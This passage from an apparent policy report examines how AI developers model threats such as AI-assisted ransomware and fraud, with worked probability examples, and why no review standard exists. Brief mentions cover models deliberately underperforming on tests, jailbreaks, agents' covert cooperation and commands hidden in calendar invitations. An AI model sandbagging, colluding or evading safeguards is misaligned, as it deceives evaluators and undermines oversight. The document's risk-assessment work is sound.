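A developer can test whether its reviewers would notice such errors. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities, and the reasons given for them, before asking a cybersecurity expert to review all twelve. The expert objected to all three. Others could repeat this test with little effort, and could plant a false step in the same way. But it involved one reviewer and three errors, and a reviewer may notice a large error and miss a moderate one. Reviewers who receive a finished model may also shift their own estimates towards its figures, as the same research group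 acknowledges.

Surveys can help check assumptions about what attackers have access to. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) compared the six most-studied attacks on AI systems with the way 271 industry practitioners used AI. All six were applicable in practice, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information that is rarely available in real settings. The answers describe how AI was used a few years ago, so the survey is now more useful as an example of the method than as evidence of current use. The developer of the email assistant could similarly ask its business customers whether they let the assistant send messages without approval.

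Some assumptions need only a direct check. In the testing accidents of 2026, for example, somebody could have tested the assumption that the computers had no internet connection.

Assumptions can also become false after a team has checked them. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe recommended recording each assumption with its evidence and a level of confidence, so that maintainers can see which assumptions new information has undermined. An entry for the email assistant might read: "Fraudsters open new accounts. Evidence: 40 cases from last year. Confidence: moderate. Review if more than a tenth of fraud reports involve accounts over a year old." Most participants thought that teams should update the threat model in response to events such as a much more capable AI model or a new kind of attack, not only on a fixed schedule.

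### Turning a pathway into a number

Quantitative risk modelling estimates how much harm to expect from a pathway. Murray and colleagues set out a six-step method for doing this. An invented example of ransomware attacks on small businesses can illustrate the method.

The analysts first choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. The lists that Murray's team used give 560 combinations, far too many to model, so the team kept only those that were plausible, mostly had historical precedents, and seemed likely to change with AI. This selection favours familiar attacks, which the team considers defensible for a twelve-month forecast.

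They then break each scenario into parts that someone can estimate: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack. Suppose 20 gangs each make 10 attempts a year, or 200 in total. To succeed, a gang must break in, take control of the network and lock the files.

Smaller steps in a threat model are easier to estimate and to connect with tests of AI models. But if the steps are too small, one expert may imagine a stolen password while another imagines a software flaw, and their combined estimates may describe an attack that could never happen.

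The third step is to estimate the risk without AI, using past attack rates, incident reports and expert review. In the example, the chances of success at the attack's three steps are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. The expected number of successful attacks is 200 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 10. At $200,000 each, they cause $2 million of damage a year.

Next, the analysts choose measurements of an AI model's ability that are relevant to each part of the scenario. Murray's team used benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) because they are cheap and work for many AI models. The team considers uplift studies and red-teaming more comprehensive, but these cost more and their results quickly go out of date.

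No formula converts a benchmark score into a criminal's chance of success, so the fifth step relies on expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting and combining experts' estimates when data are lacking. The experts suppose that a particular test task is the hardest one an AI model can reliably solve, then estimate how likely a gang with full access to that AI model would be to succeed at a given step. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty.

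For each question, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the truth lies in that range. The experts first answer alone, then discuss their reasons and revise their answers. The analysts then combine the revised answers. Asking for the range and the confidence separately is meant to reduce overconfidence.

The final step is to combine the estimates. In the example, AI raises the number of attempts to 300 and the chances of success to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3.

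| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 200 | 300 |
| Chance of breaking in | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Chance of taking control of the network | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Chance of locking the files | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Successful attacks a year | 10 | 27 |
| Damage at $200,000 each | $2 million | $5.4 million |

None of the inputs rises by more than half, but the damage becomes 2.7 times as large.

Real models use ranges instead of single values. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a value for each input at random from its range, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. Analysts use the results to estimate how likely different amounts of damage are, such as the chance that losses will exceed $10 million.

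### How errors multiply

Small errors in the steps can produce a large error in the final estimate. Suppose the true chances without AI are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, but the team overstates each by 20% and uses 0.6, 0.48 and 0.3. The estimated number of successful attacks rises from 10 to about 17, and the damage from $2 million to about $3.5 million. Both estimates are 73% too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.728. With ten steps, the same error in each would make the result about six times the true value.

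In the example, AI multiplies the chance that an attempt succeeds by 1.8. An error of 20% per step is therefore almost as large as the effect the team wants to measure. The error cancels out in the comparison if it is the same with and without AI, but not if the experts are accurate about past attacks and overrate AI.

Errors about AI probably point the same way, so they may not offset one another as errors in different directions can. Jackson and colleagues note that an AI model's abilities at different steps tend to rise together. An AI model that is useful for writing malicious software, for example, is probably also useful for evading detection. An expert who underrates it at one of these tasks may well underrate it at the other.

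Multiplying the estimates for each step can also give the wrong answer even when every estimate is correct. Suppose half the businesses are poorly protected and half are well protected.

| Step | Poorly protected | Well protected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Taking control of the network | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Locking the files | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The averages are the same as before, so multiplying them again gives 10 successful attacks out of 200. But 100 attempts on poorly protected businesses would produce 25.2 successes (100 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.45), and 100 attempts on the others would produce 0.1. The correct total is about 25, nearly as many as the 27 in the earlier example with AI.

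The multiplication fails because the steps depend on each other. A gang that has broken in is probably attacking a poorly protected business, so its chance of taking control is higher than the average across all businesses. The team should use the chance of taking control given that the gang has broken in, which is 0.58 here rather than 0.4.

Murray and colleagues therefore ask experts to estimate each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded. This is the right remedy in principle, but experts must picture the businesses that remain at each stage. The method also leaves out some links, such as the possibility that more criminals may attempt an attack once it becomes easier.

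Modelling every link between inputs becomes impractical as inputs are added. Jackson and colleagues point out that 5 inputs form 10 pairs and 10 inputs form 45, and any pair could be related. Most current risk models treat the inputs as independent, an assumption that Jackson and colleagues say "is rarely justified". A practical compromise is to look for one or two strong shared causes, such as how well protected a business is, and model each resulting group separately.

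Problems in testing the AI model can also make several estimates wrong at once. If testers fail to draw out the model's full ability, or the model deliberately underperforms, every estimate that depends on its scores will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect this uncertainty to be larger than that in any other input, but they did not include it in their calculations.

### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

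Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They compared the expected damage from attackers with no useful AI, attackers with unrestricted access to the best AI as of October 2025, and attackers with AI that could reliably solve every task in two benchmarks. The benchmarks were Cybench, which consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

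| Attacker | Attack | Estimated damage with the AI of October 2025, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Phishing, then changing the bank details on an invoice | Higher, with the largest rise of the nine |
| Individual or very small group | Stealing data with bought passwords and demanding money | Higher |
| Individual or very small group | Stealing passwords by phishing and selling them | Higher |
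| Criminal group of about ten professionals | Flooding a company's services with traffic | Higher |
| Criminal group of about ten professionals | Ransomware against a small or medium-sized business | Higher |
| Criminal group of about ten professionals | Ransomware against a large business | Lower |
| Leading state-level group | Sabotage of a regional electricity company | Higher |
| Leading state-level group | Sabotage of a major electricity company | Higher |
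| Top unit of a leading cyber power | Stealing a defence contractor's secrets | Lower |

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The nine estimated the effect of AI on only one of the attacks, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. That alone required about 50 estimates from each person, with ranges and reasons, and took weeks or months of part-time work.

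For the other eight attacks, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play the roles of five cybersecurity experts. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values. Most of the findings therefore depend on an AI model's judgement of how much AI helps criminals.

The nine human experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the cost of an attack, than for probabilities. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while a quantity has no upper limit. The experts' disagreement about quantities also grew as the researchers asked about more capable AI.

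Some experts seemed too confident given how far their estimates were from the rest of the group's. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's might reasonably give a wide range. The researchers used a correlation to measure how closely each expert followed this pattern, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. They don't measure accuracy, because the whole group could be wrong.

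Some estimates also seemed to contain simple mistakes. One expert's estimate for attacks with AI was only a third of the figure for attacks without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

The experts disagreed particularly about whether AI would help a gang get its ransom. Some thought AI could find more damaging data and write more persuasive messages, especially for criminals who aren't fluent in English. Others thought payment depended on company policy, and that professional negotiators working with the police would outperform an AI. Many found it hard to infer anything about negotiation from a hacking test.

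For the same attack, the AI-generated probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% apart. The AI-generated estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the human ones. When the estimates were combined, the humans' figure for how much AI increases the damage could be more than ten times the AI's. The figures for the other eight attacks may therefore be much too low, or the human estimates may have been much too high.

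The two attacks for which AI appeared to reduce the damage show how the method can affect the result. The AI estimator's explanation was that the tools of the time might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But it also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the earlier estimates without AI, which included a few very large values that pulled up the average. Without such values the average falls, even if nothing about the attack has changed.

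Linking benchmark scores to estimates added another error. The method assumes that an AI model that can solve a hard task can also solve every easier one. But the best BountyBench result the researchers knew of came from an AI system that solved tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47 in difficulty. These ranks add up to 113, which is close to the sum of ranks 1 to 14 (105), so the researchers treated the system as if it could solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The experts therefore estimated the effect of an AI with noticeably different abilities from the real one.

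The nine models also leave out defenders' responses and assume that attackers can get around an AI model's safeguards. Neither benchmark tests phishing or other ways of deceiving people, although phishing had the largest estimated increase. AI models have improved a great deal since October 2025, so the column in the table is now a historical estimate.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They published them partly so that other experts could see which inputs they disagree with. Someone who thinks AI won't help with ransom negotiations, for instance, can change that estimate and see how much the total changes.

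### What uplift trials can test

Even when nobody can check a whole risk model, researchers can check part of it with an uplift trial, in which they randomly assign people to work with or without an AI system. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing the results with the model's estimates before using the results to update those estimates. Otherwise, the comparison can't show how accurate the original estimates were.

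In the ransomware example, about 50% of participants without AI and 60% of those with it should manage to break into a practice network. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 390 people in each group. With 20 in each group, the chance would be only about 10%. A small trial that finds no significant difference is therefore poor evidence that AI gives no uplift.

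A trial can also show that the threat model's steps are wrong. If participants with access to AI write working malicious software but give up because they can't find a suitable target, the team has learned that finding a target should be a separate step.

Trials have limits that a larger budget can't fully remove. Murray and colleagues note that nobody can run a realistic trial with the world's best state hackers attacking espionage targets. Trials also cover only existing AI systems, but a developer may need to prepare for the next one. Volunteers don't face arrest, and they may give up sooner than someone who expects to earn $200,000. If researchers test each step with different volunteers, they won't learn how success at one step affects the next.

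### Comparing estimates with records

For common harms, a team can compare its estimates with what happened. Suppose a risk model predicts 10 successful ransomware attacks in a year and 27 occur. If the attacks are independent and the true average is 10, the probability of 27 or more is less than one in 100,000, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference.

The team won't have a full count of attacks. Murray and colleagues point out that attackers publish little and mainly mention their successes, while victims may keep quiet to protect their reputations. Suppose there are 27 successful attacks but only 40% of the victims report them. The records will then show about 11, almost the same number as predicted for a world without AI. The team therefore needs to estimate what share of victims report attacks, and that estimate can be wrong too.

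It is also hard to tell how much AI contributed to an attack. According to Jackson and colleagues, databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI played a part. As criminals use AI for more of their routine work, fewer attacks without it will be left for comparison. Even an accurate count of attacks may then be of little use for measuring uplift.

Stating predictions in advance makes it harder to explain away a poor result. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions for cyber uplift trials before the trials start. They also suggest comparing their models with the trends security companies observe. One of their ransomware models predicts that each gang will make substantially more attempts once AI can solve all the BountyBench tasks, and they think the increase should be large enough for those companies to notice.

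A useful prediction specifies a quantity, a period, a source of data and a range, so that it can be proved wrong. For example, a team might predict that one named insurer will record between 22 and 32 successful attacks on small businesses next year. "Ransomware will increase significantly" is too vague, because almost any result could be read as consistent with it. One wrong prediction might be bad luck, so a team should make many. If it gives 20 ranges and is 90% confident in each, about 18 should contain the true value. If only 11 do, the team is overconfident and should widen its future ranges.

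A correct prediction may not confirm the pathway behind it. Attacks might rise as predicted, but because a new gang appeared or because ransom payments became easier to hide. AI and the number of attacks are both changing quickly, so it is hard to attribute a change in one to the other. Predictions about individual steps help, because a rise in break-ins with no change in attempts would have fewer possible explanations than a rise in total losses.

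### Why records can't validate estimates of rare catastrophes

Suppose one team estimates that the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 per year, and another puts it at 1 in 100. Ten years without a catastrophe would be consistent with both estimates, since the probability of that outcome is 99% under the first and 90% under the second. Rejecting the second estimate at the usual 95% level of confidence would take about 300 years without a catastrophe. The risk would also have to stay constant throughout, and AI systems change far too quickly for that to happen.

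Jackson and colleagues explain that the catastrophes AI risk models describe have not happened, and that near misses are poorly documented. Records of other dangers cover longer periods and more events. Insurers, for example, can compare a model of flood risk with past floods. Waiting for enough catastrophes to test AI risk models would defeat their purpose.

Past experience can still rule out some estimates. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk so far. But attackers had less capable AI in those years, so this limit is much weaker evidence about the risk over the next few years.

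Teams can test some parts of a rare pathway separately. For example, researchers can measure whether an AI model helps novices with laboratory work, but they can't measure in the same way how many people would attempt an attack or whether the police would stop them. A good result for the laboratory step therefore supports only one of the numbers the team multiplies together.

The average damage can also be misleading when a few events cause most of the harm. Suppose that 26 of the 27 ransomware attacks cost $200,000 each, but one spreads through a software supplier and costs $100 million. The total is about $105 million, rather than $5.4 million. A team that looked at records from an ordinary year might miss such an attack. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates these risks, because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average rather than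 the full spread of outcomes. They recommend modelling extreme events separately.

Without records, a team can at least find out which inputs matter most by running a sensitivity analysis, in which it changes one input at a time and observes the effect on the result. If the chance of breaking in is somewhere between 0.55 and 0.65, the estimated damage varies by less than a fifth. If the damage per attack could be anywhere from $50,000 to $2 million, the total could vary by a factor of 40, so the team should spend its research budget on estimating the damage. Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether the same inputs remain the most important when different experts supply the estimates, although a model can pass both checks and still be inaccurate.

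### The dispute over false precision

Supporters of quantitative risk modelling argue that numbers make mistakes easier to find. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage. If consistent records show no increase, the team knows it should review its estimates, which it could not tell from a prediction of "significant" damage. People can also use numbers to compare an AI risk with other risks or with a regulator's limit.

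Verbal ratings can also hide disagreement. Two reviewers may both call a risk "low" when one means 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 100,000. Anthropic's ratings of "very low" and "low" have the same weakness.

Critics reply that a guess expressed as a number can look like a measurement. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants doubted the available data justify very detailed models. Extra detail can give a "false sense of accuracy" while making the result depend on more assumptions that nobody can check. The nine cyber models give some support to this concern, because people and an AI estimator answered the same questions and their totals could differ more than tenfold.

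One option is to rate risks in broad categories instead of precise numbers. Touzet and colleagues cite the UK's National Risk Register, which places risks such as pandemics and cyberattacks on a grid of likelihood and impact. The categories have set scoring rules, so they are more informative than an undefined "low", but they don't imply that anyone knows the exact risk. The disadvantage is that a safeguard could halve a risk without moving it into a lower category.

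A team can also build several models with different assumptions and compare them, as climate scientists do. Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement about which safeguard works best may matter more than agreement about the amount of damage. Where the models disagree, the team can find out which assumption is responsible. But models that use the same experts or benchmarks can agree because they share a mistake.

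The precision a team needs depends on the decision. Suppose it can afford only one of two safeguards against the ransomware attacks in the example with AI. The first would cut attempts from 300 to 200, leaving 18 successful attacks and $3.6 million of damage. The second would halve the attackers' chance of locking the files, leaving an average of 13.5 successful attacks and $2.7 million of damage. The second is better even if the other estimates are badly wrong, because it removes half the damage while the first removes a third. The team only has to be right about what each safeguard does, including how attackers would respond.

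Now suppose a regulator sets a limit of $5 million a year. The estimate of $5.4 million is over the limit, but if the team has overstated each of the three steps by 20%, the correct figure is about $3.1 million, which is under it. The estimates are therefore not accurate enough to decide whether the risk is acceptable, even though they were accurate enough to choose a safeguard.

Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest using cautious, upper-end estimates to enforce limits and rougher ones to set priorities. They also warn that most risk models cover only some scenarios, so their totals may be closer to a minimum than to a best estimate. A developer whose modelled scenarios add up to $4 million has not shown that it is under a $5 million limit, because the omitted scenarios could easily account for the difference.

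## Why no standard has formed and what could be agreed

A standard for threat modelling could specify the method developers use, the documents they keep, how those documents are reviewed, or any combination. There are six main explanations for why no standard exists, and they do not all block the same kind of agreement. The table gives a rough judgement of each explanation.

| Explanation | Does it block agreement on method? | On documentation? | On review? |
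|---|---|---|---|
| Security and safety are separate traditions | Partly | No | Partly, because a reviewer trained in one may misjudge work from the other |
| AI systems change quickly | Yes, for detailed procedures | No, if documents carry dates and versions | Partly, because a review soon goes out of date |
| Severe harm has little history | Yes | No | Partly, because reviewers can check reasoning but often not estimates |
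| Developers and governments keep details secret | Hardly | Partly, because they can't publish everything | Yes |
| Developers gain from a narrow scope | Partly | Partly, because a written exclusion invites criticism | Yes |
| People disagree about which harms count | Partly, because different harms suit different methods | No, if developers record what they exclude | Partly, because reviewers need a scope to judge against |

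### Obstacles to a common method

Security engineers and safety engineers mean different things by "threat modelling", and even the official definitions of risk differ. Ziosi and colleagues explain that risk under ISO 31000 can include opportunities, whereas ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. Their paper takes its structure from ISO 31000 and gives priority to the safety content of Guide 51, so the two are not hard to combine. Security specialists have also adapted a method from safety engineering. According to Touzet and colleagues, they have increasingly used STPA-Sec, a version of STPA, since the mid-2010s.

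The separate traditions help explain why AI developers did not inherit a single method. They don't explain why there is no common document, because engineers from either tradition can write down a source, a series of steps and a result.

The speed of change is a bigger obstacle. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* updates a "unified and comprehensive" taxonomy of AI risks that the company had introduced only nine months earlier. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has published a new version of its governance framework every year since 2024. The latest, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), has a separate appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. Civil aviation, by contrast, took from the late 1990s into the 2010s to move from fixed design rules to a system in which companies look for hazards themselves. If a committee took that long to write detailed instructions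 for AI systems, those systems would no longer be in use when it published them.

General methods last longer. Security teams still use STRIDE on software its inventors could not have foreseen, because its categories are broad and don't depend on particular products. TC260 has also kept its basic plan of pairing risks with countermeasures through every revision.

There are too few past cases to choose easily between methods on evidence. If two teams disagree about how to model a catastrophe, neither can point to a record of correct predictions. Records of lesser harms are also incomplete. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may contain the most publicised events and miss more probable or severe ones. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting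 incidents and sharing near misses.

Developers could still agree on common documents. These would help to end the shortage, because researchers could compare what many developers expected with what happened later.

### Obstacles to outside review

In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities but decided not to publish it, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks reported in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (2026). It was still secret in October, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026), so outsiders could not adopt or criticise it.

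Some of a threat model's contents may deserve secrecy, such as test results that would show an AI model is close to being useful for weapons. But a government can explain how to build an attack tree without publishing one for a pathogen. Secrecy is a much bigger obstacle to review, because a reviewer has to see the tree itself.

Developers' interest in a narrow scope is harder to prove. Meta currently limits its framework to catastrophic risks in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control. Each added harm could mean more tests, safeguards and legal exposure, so a commercial motive is plausible. But a shortage of experts would produce the same list. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an anonymous American proposal, complains that companies too often put profit before public safety, yet its own hazard scale would cover almost the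 same three areas.

The conflict of interest is clearer when a developer chooses and pays its reviewer. Yet Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for governments to set the safety standards and for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. This position could be self-interested, since a company that already spends heavily on safety may gain from rules that bind its competitors, but it is still evidence that not every developer resists outside review.

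Research alone can't end the disagreement about which harms count. The World Internet Conference divides the risks into five areas: crime and misuse, the reliability of information, critical systems, slow effects on society such as those on jobs and education, and catastrophe. It considers the first three the most pressing at present. It leaves out military uses, whereas one of the three main parts of the American proposal concerns AI for defence. A developer could not satisfy both with a single list of risks. Researchers can measure how much money people lose to fraud, but they can't determine whether the maker of an email assistant should be held responsible for a gradual decline in secretarial work.

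### How *Open Problems* classifies the disagreements

Ziosi and colleagues classify the open problems in frontier AI risk management by what prevents a solution. "Lack of consensus" means scientists or engineers have not agreed on an answer. "Misalignment" means frontier AI does not fit established risk management, or challenges it. "Shortcomings in implementation" means people broadly agree on what to do but do it badly or not at all.

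They classify the comprehensiveness of risk models under "lack of consensus" and the combination of different kinds of evidence in those models under "misalignment".

The email assistant illustrates the difference. Its developer has no procedure for proving that the threat model is complete, because there is no accepted test of whether a model includes every pathway that matters. For combining evidence, methods exist in another field but don't transfer directly. Suppose tests show that the assistant can keep up 200 deceptive conversations at once, usage data show that few customers write to strangers, and banks report a rise in fraud. Nuclear engineers have established ways to turn component tests, historical records and expert judgement into failure rates, but the developer can't simply insert a score for deceptive conversation into the same calculation, because the score is not a failure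 rate.

The classification affects who should work on each problem. A standards committee can't settle a scientific question by voting. If it required "comprehensive" threat models today, each developer would have to invent its own test of comprehensiveness. Experiments, such as measuring how many planted problems different teams find, would help more. A committee could work on how to combine evidence by adapting existing techniques with help from risk managers in other industries.

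More research would help less with the problems of implementation, which Ziosi's team says include keeping outside assessors independent and getting developers to consider foreseeable misuse. Regulators could make progress on both by changing who pays the assessors, who chooses them, and what happens to developers that don't do the work.

Some of the labels are debatable. The researchers put the search for unprecedented events under misalignment, although such events are a large part of why comprehensiveness is difficult. They drew their list from a literature review and call it illustrative, so the labels are best read as informed judgements about where to start.

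### Nuclear power and software security

Nuclear power is the usual example of an industry with a strong standard. Touzet and colleagues trace its probabilistic methods to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which combined fault trees and event trees to estimate the likelihood and consequences of accidents. These methods became much more influential after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when equipment failures and human errors combined in a way that older analyses had struggled to predict.

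Assessors now work at three levels. They estimate how often the reactor core might be damaged, then how likely radioactive material is to escape the containment building, and finally what a release would do to people and the environment. National regulators, following standards from the International Atomic Energy Agency, also require fixed pass-or-fail tests. Engineers must show that the plant would stay within safe limits in a set of severe but credible accidents, such as a break in a major coolant pipe, even under pessimistic assumptions and however unlikely each accident is.

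Software security has no single method for threat modelling. One team may use STRIDE, another may use PASTA, which has seven stages that go from a company's objectives to the impact of an attack, and a third may use STPA-Sec to look for unsafe interactions. Insurers favour methods that express risk in money, such as FAIR, which uses Monte Carlo simulation to estimate expected losses.

Security specialists do widely share a way of reporting software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). It rates the severity of each flaw, so teams that use different methods to find flaws can describe them on the same scale. The score largely leaves out how likely anyone is to exploit the flaw in a particular setting, so it is not a full estimate of risk.

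| | Nuclear power | Software security | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | Engineers designed it from known parts | Programmers wrote it, but it connects to many other systems | Developers trained it and can't fully explain how it works |
| Evidence about failures | Component tests and historical records | Scarce, because victims and attackers say little | Scarce, especially for severe harm |
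| Main source of danger | Equipment failure and human error | Attackers who adapt | Attackers who adapt, accidents, and the AI's own conduct |
| Methods | Probabilistic assessment and fixed accident tests | Many | Many |
| Common element | Modelling and tests that follow international standards | A severity scale | Capability thresholds, which each company sets for itself |

Software security is the closer precedent for choosing a method. Its analysts also face opponents who respond to defences, and the systems they study also change before anyone has collected much data. Touzet and colleagues argue that a fixed list of accidents would not work for AI because a general-purpose model has too many uses and may develop unexpected abilities, because it may find ways around a safety rule, and because nobody can directly test some catastrophes, such as loss of control.

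When it comes to review, AI is closer to nuclear power than to software security. A company with insecure software often suffers some of the damage itself and can change its supplier. People killed in a pandemic that an AI model helped to start would have had no contract with the developer and no chance to choose a safer one. That is a good reason for a public authority to insist on review, as regulators do for reactors, even if it can't yet say which method developers should use.

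The researchers want AI developers to combine probabilistic estimates with firm guarantees against the worst outcomes, because all five industries they examined use some mix of both. They acknowledge that nobody can currently give such guarantees for frontier models and call for research into provably safe AI systems. Five industries are a small sample, and none of them had to assess a product as general as a frontier model.

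### Proposals so far

Touzet and colleagues offer one option for dividing the work. Developers would have to do the threat modelling and account for the links between steps. Experts would audit the modelling, and regulators would set a limit and use it to decide whether a developer could release its AI model.

Governments could introduce the modelling and the audits well before the limit. The limit is useful only if the estimates are accurate enough to show whether a model exceeds it, and the gap between human and AI estimates of the same cyberattack suggests that they often aren't that accurate. The researchers also leave open who would write the rules and whether AI needs an international body like those for aviation and nuclear energy.

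The unsigned American proposal goes further. Under it, NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and several defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI models, with required safeguards for each level. They would publish the scale within six months and test it against real incidents. The precedents are the Department of Energy's categories of nuclear hazard and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Teams of federal examiners would work inside the companies with full access to their models, much as examiners oversee large banks. Suppliers of AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions could face civil liability if they knowingly concealed serious risks.

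A common scale would make models easier to compare, but it could not replace threat modelling. A laboratory usually knows which pathogen it holds and can look up the right biosafety level, whereas an AI developer has to discover what its model can do, and can assign the right level only if somebody has thought of the relevant pathway. Companies might also adapt their products or descriptions to fall just inside a lower level. Ziosi and colleagues warn that classification schemes are open to this kind of gaming.

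The examiners might improve threat models more than the scale would. If they work inside a company while it builds a model, they can point out a missing pathway before the tests begin. But the proposal would have them concentrate on national security, so they would probably not look for email fraud.

The Frontier Model Forum has tried to bring its members' practices closer together by comparing their thresholds and describing common approaches. It has also proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past an AI model's safeguards. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scale resembles CVSS and takes account of what a jailbreak lets people do, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. Companies could adopt the scale without agreeing on how to look for jailbreaks. It would help them compare the jailbreaks they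 find, but not judge whether a whole threat model is sound.

In China, Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk management framework in 2025, and TC260 now has an appendix with principles for grading AI risks. An international hazard scale would therefore have to accommodate at least one existing grading system. Ziosi and colleagues list the Concordia framework among several separate efforts, which they warn may duplicate one another or leave developers unsure which to follow.

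People from these groups do talk to one another. The steering committee of Casper and Mindermann's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a report on AI safety, included members from the Frontier Model Forum, Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They took part as individuals, so their involvement doesn't commit their employers to a standard.

Law professors and companies have made broader proposals. Martin and Kelly's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) argues that governments can constrain AI development in ways that people can verify, report and independently audit. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks for harmonised rules on transparency and accountability, and for stronger public institutions to test models before release. Like Microsoft's proposal, these deal more with review than with how to build a threat model.

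### The case against a standard

If every developer uses the same method, they may all miss the same pathway. Suppose ten developers face a new kind of fraud, and any method has a 30% chance of missing it. If they all use one method and get the same result, there is a 30% chance that all ten miss it. If they use ten methods that fail independently, that chance falls to about six in a million (0.3^10).

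But the chance that at least one of the ten developers misses the fraud rises from 30% to about 97% (1 − 0.7^10). Using many methods makes it almost certain that one developer finds the pathway and that another releases a product without a safeguard against it. Variety protects the public only if the developers that find a pathway tell the others. This is a reason not to make one method compulsory, but also to agree on a common way of recording and sharing pathways.

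Existing methods are not fully independent of one another, because the same people often develop them. Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, for example, co-wrote both the Touzet and the Ziosi papers and contributed to the World Internet Conference report. Agreement among these three works is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected groups would be.

A standard can also turn into box-ticking. Nearly all the risk sections in Hugging Face's model cards, for example, were copied from other cards. Safety cases, in which a developer presents a structured argument that its system is safe, can fail in a subtler way. Touzet and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's warning about "argumentative closure", where a persuasive argument hides dangers that nobody has examined. Leveson's remedy is to have people try to show that the system is unsafe, and a threat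 modelling standard could give reviewers that task.

Critics may also worry that a standard will preserve an immature method. Three Mile Island partly supports this worry, because the older analysis had struggled to predict that kind of accident. OpenAI recommends that governments start with safeguards that already have consensus, then learn from experience and strengthen the rules as AI improves. China's yearly revisions show that a committee can update guidance regularly, but guidance without penalties is easier to revise than law. Even guidance can stall, as NIST's draft on misuse risk has since 2025. If a standard had an expiry date, somebody would at least have to decide whether to renew it.

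Finally, a standard could give weak practices official approval. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* examines the policies of twelve developers and finds shared components such as capability thresholds and protection against theft of the model. SaferAI gives such frameworks low scores, which suggests that a standard based on what most companies already do would not be demanding. METR (2025) released a template safety framework for anyone to use, but does not believe that it is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. Customers may not notice such a caveat if a company advertises that it "meets the standard".

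### A standard for records and review

Most of these objections are weaker against a standard that specifies what a developer must record and who must review it, but leaves the method open. The table uses invented entries to show what such a record might contain for the email assistant.

| What the developer records | Entry for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Scope and exclusions, with reasons | Excludes job losses among secretaries, because the team can't trace them to one product |
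| Methods and their starting points | STRIDE, starting from data flows; a tree that works back from stolen savings |
| Pathways, including rejected ones | Rejected: fake court orders. Reason: the assistant refused in all 300 tests |
| Assumptions, evidence and conditions for review | Users read drafts. Evidence: the median approval takes 14 seconds. Review if it falls below 5 |
| Reviewers, their access and any refusals | A fraud investigator asked for the monitor's settings; the company refused |
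| Changes since the last version | Added commands hidden in calendar invitations after a tester found one |

Developers could put dangerous details in a confidential part of the form that only cleared reviewers read. People who disagree about which harms count could still use the same form, because it requires a reason for each exclusion but doesn't specify which exclusions are acceptable. A new kind of AI system would require new entries but probably not a new form.

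The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme shows how strict a record can be. As Touzet and colleagues explain, its engineers must support each certification with "objective quality evidence", meaning statements of fact that others can verify through observation, measurement or testing. The programme refuses certification without this evidence, however good the engineers are. It does not certify submarines on the basis of probabilistic estimates, because nobody can verify those estimates.

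AI developers could not meet this rule for most estimates of rare catastrophes, but they could still mark every claim as either checkable or a matter of judgement. For example, reviewers could check the table's 14-second approval time against the company's logs. The claim that users read the draft in that time would count as a judgement unless the company had tested it.

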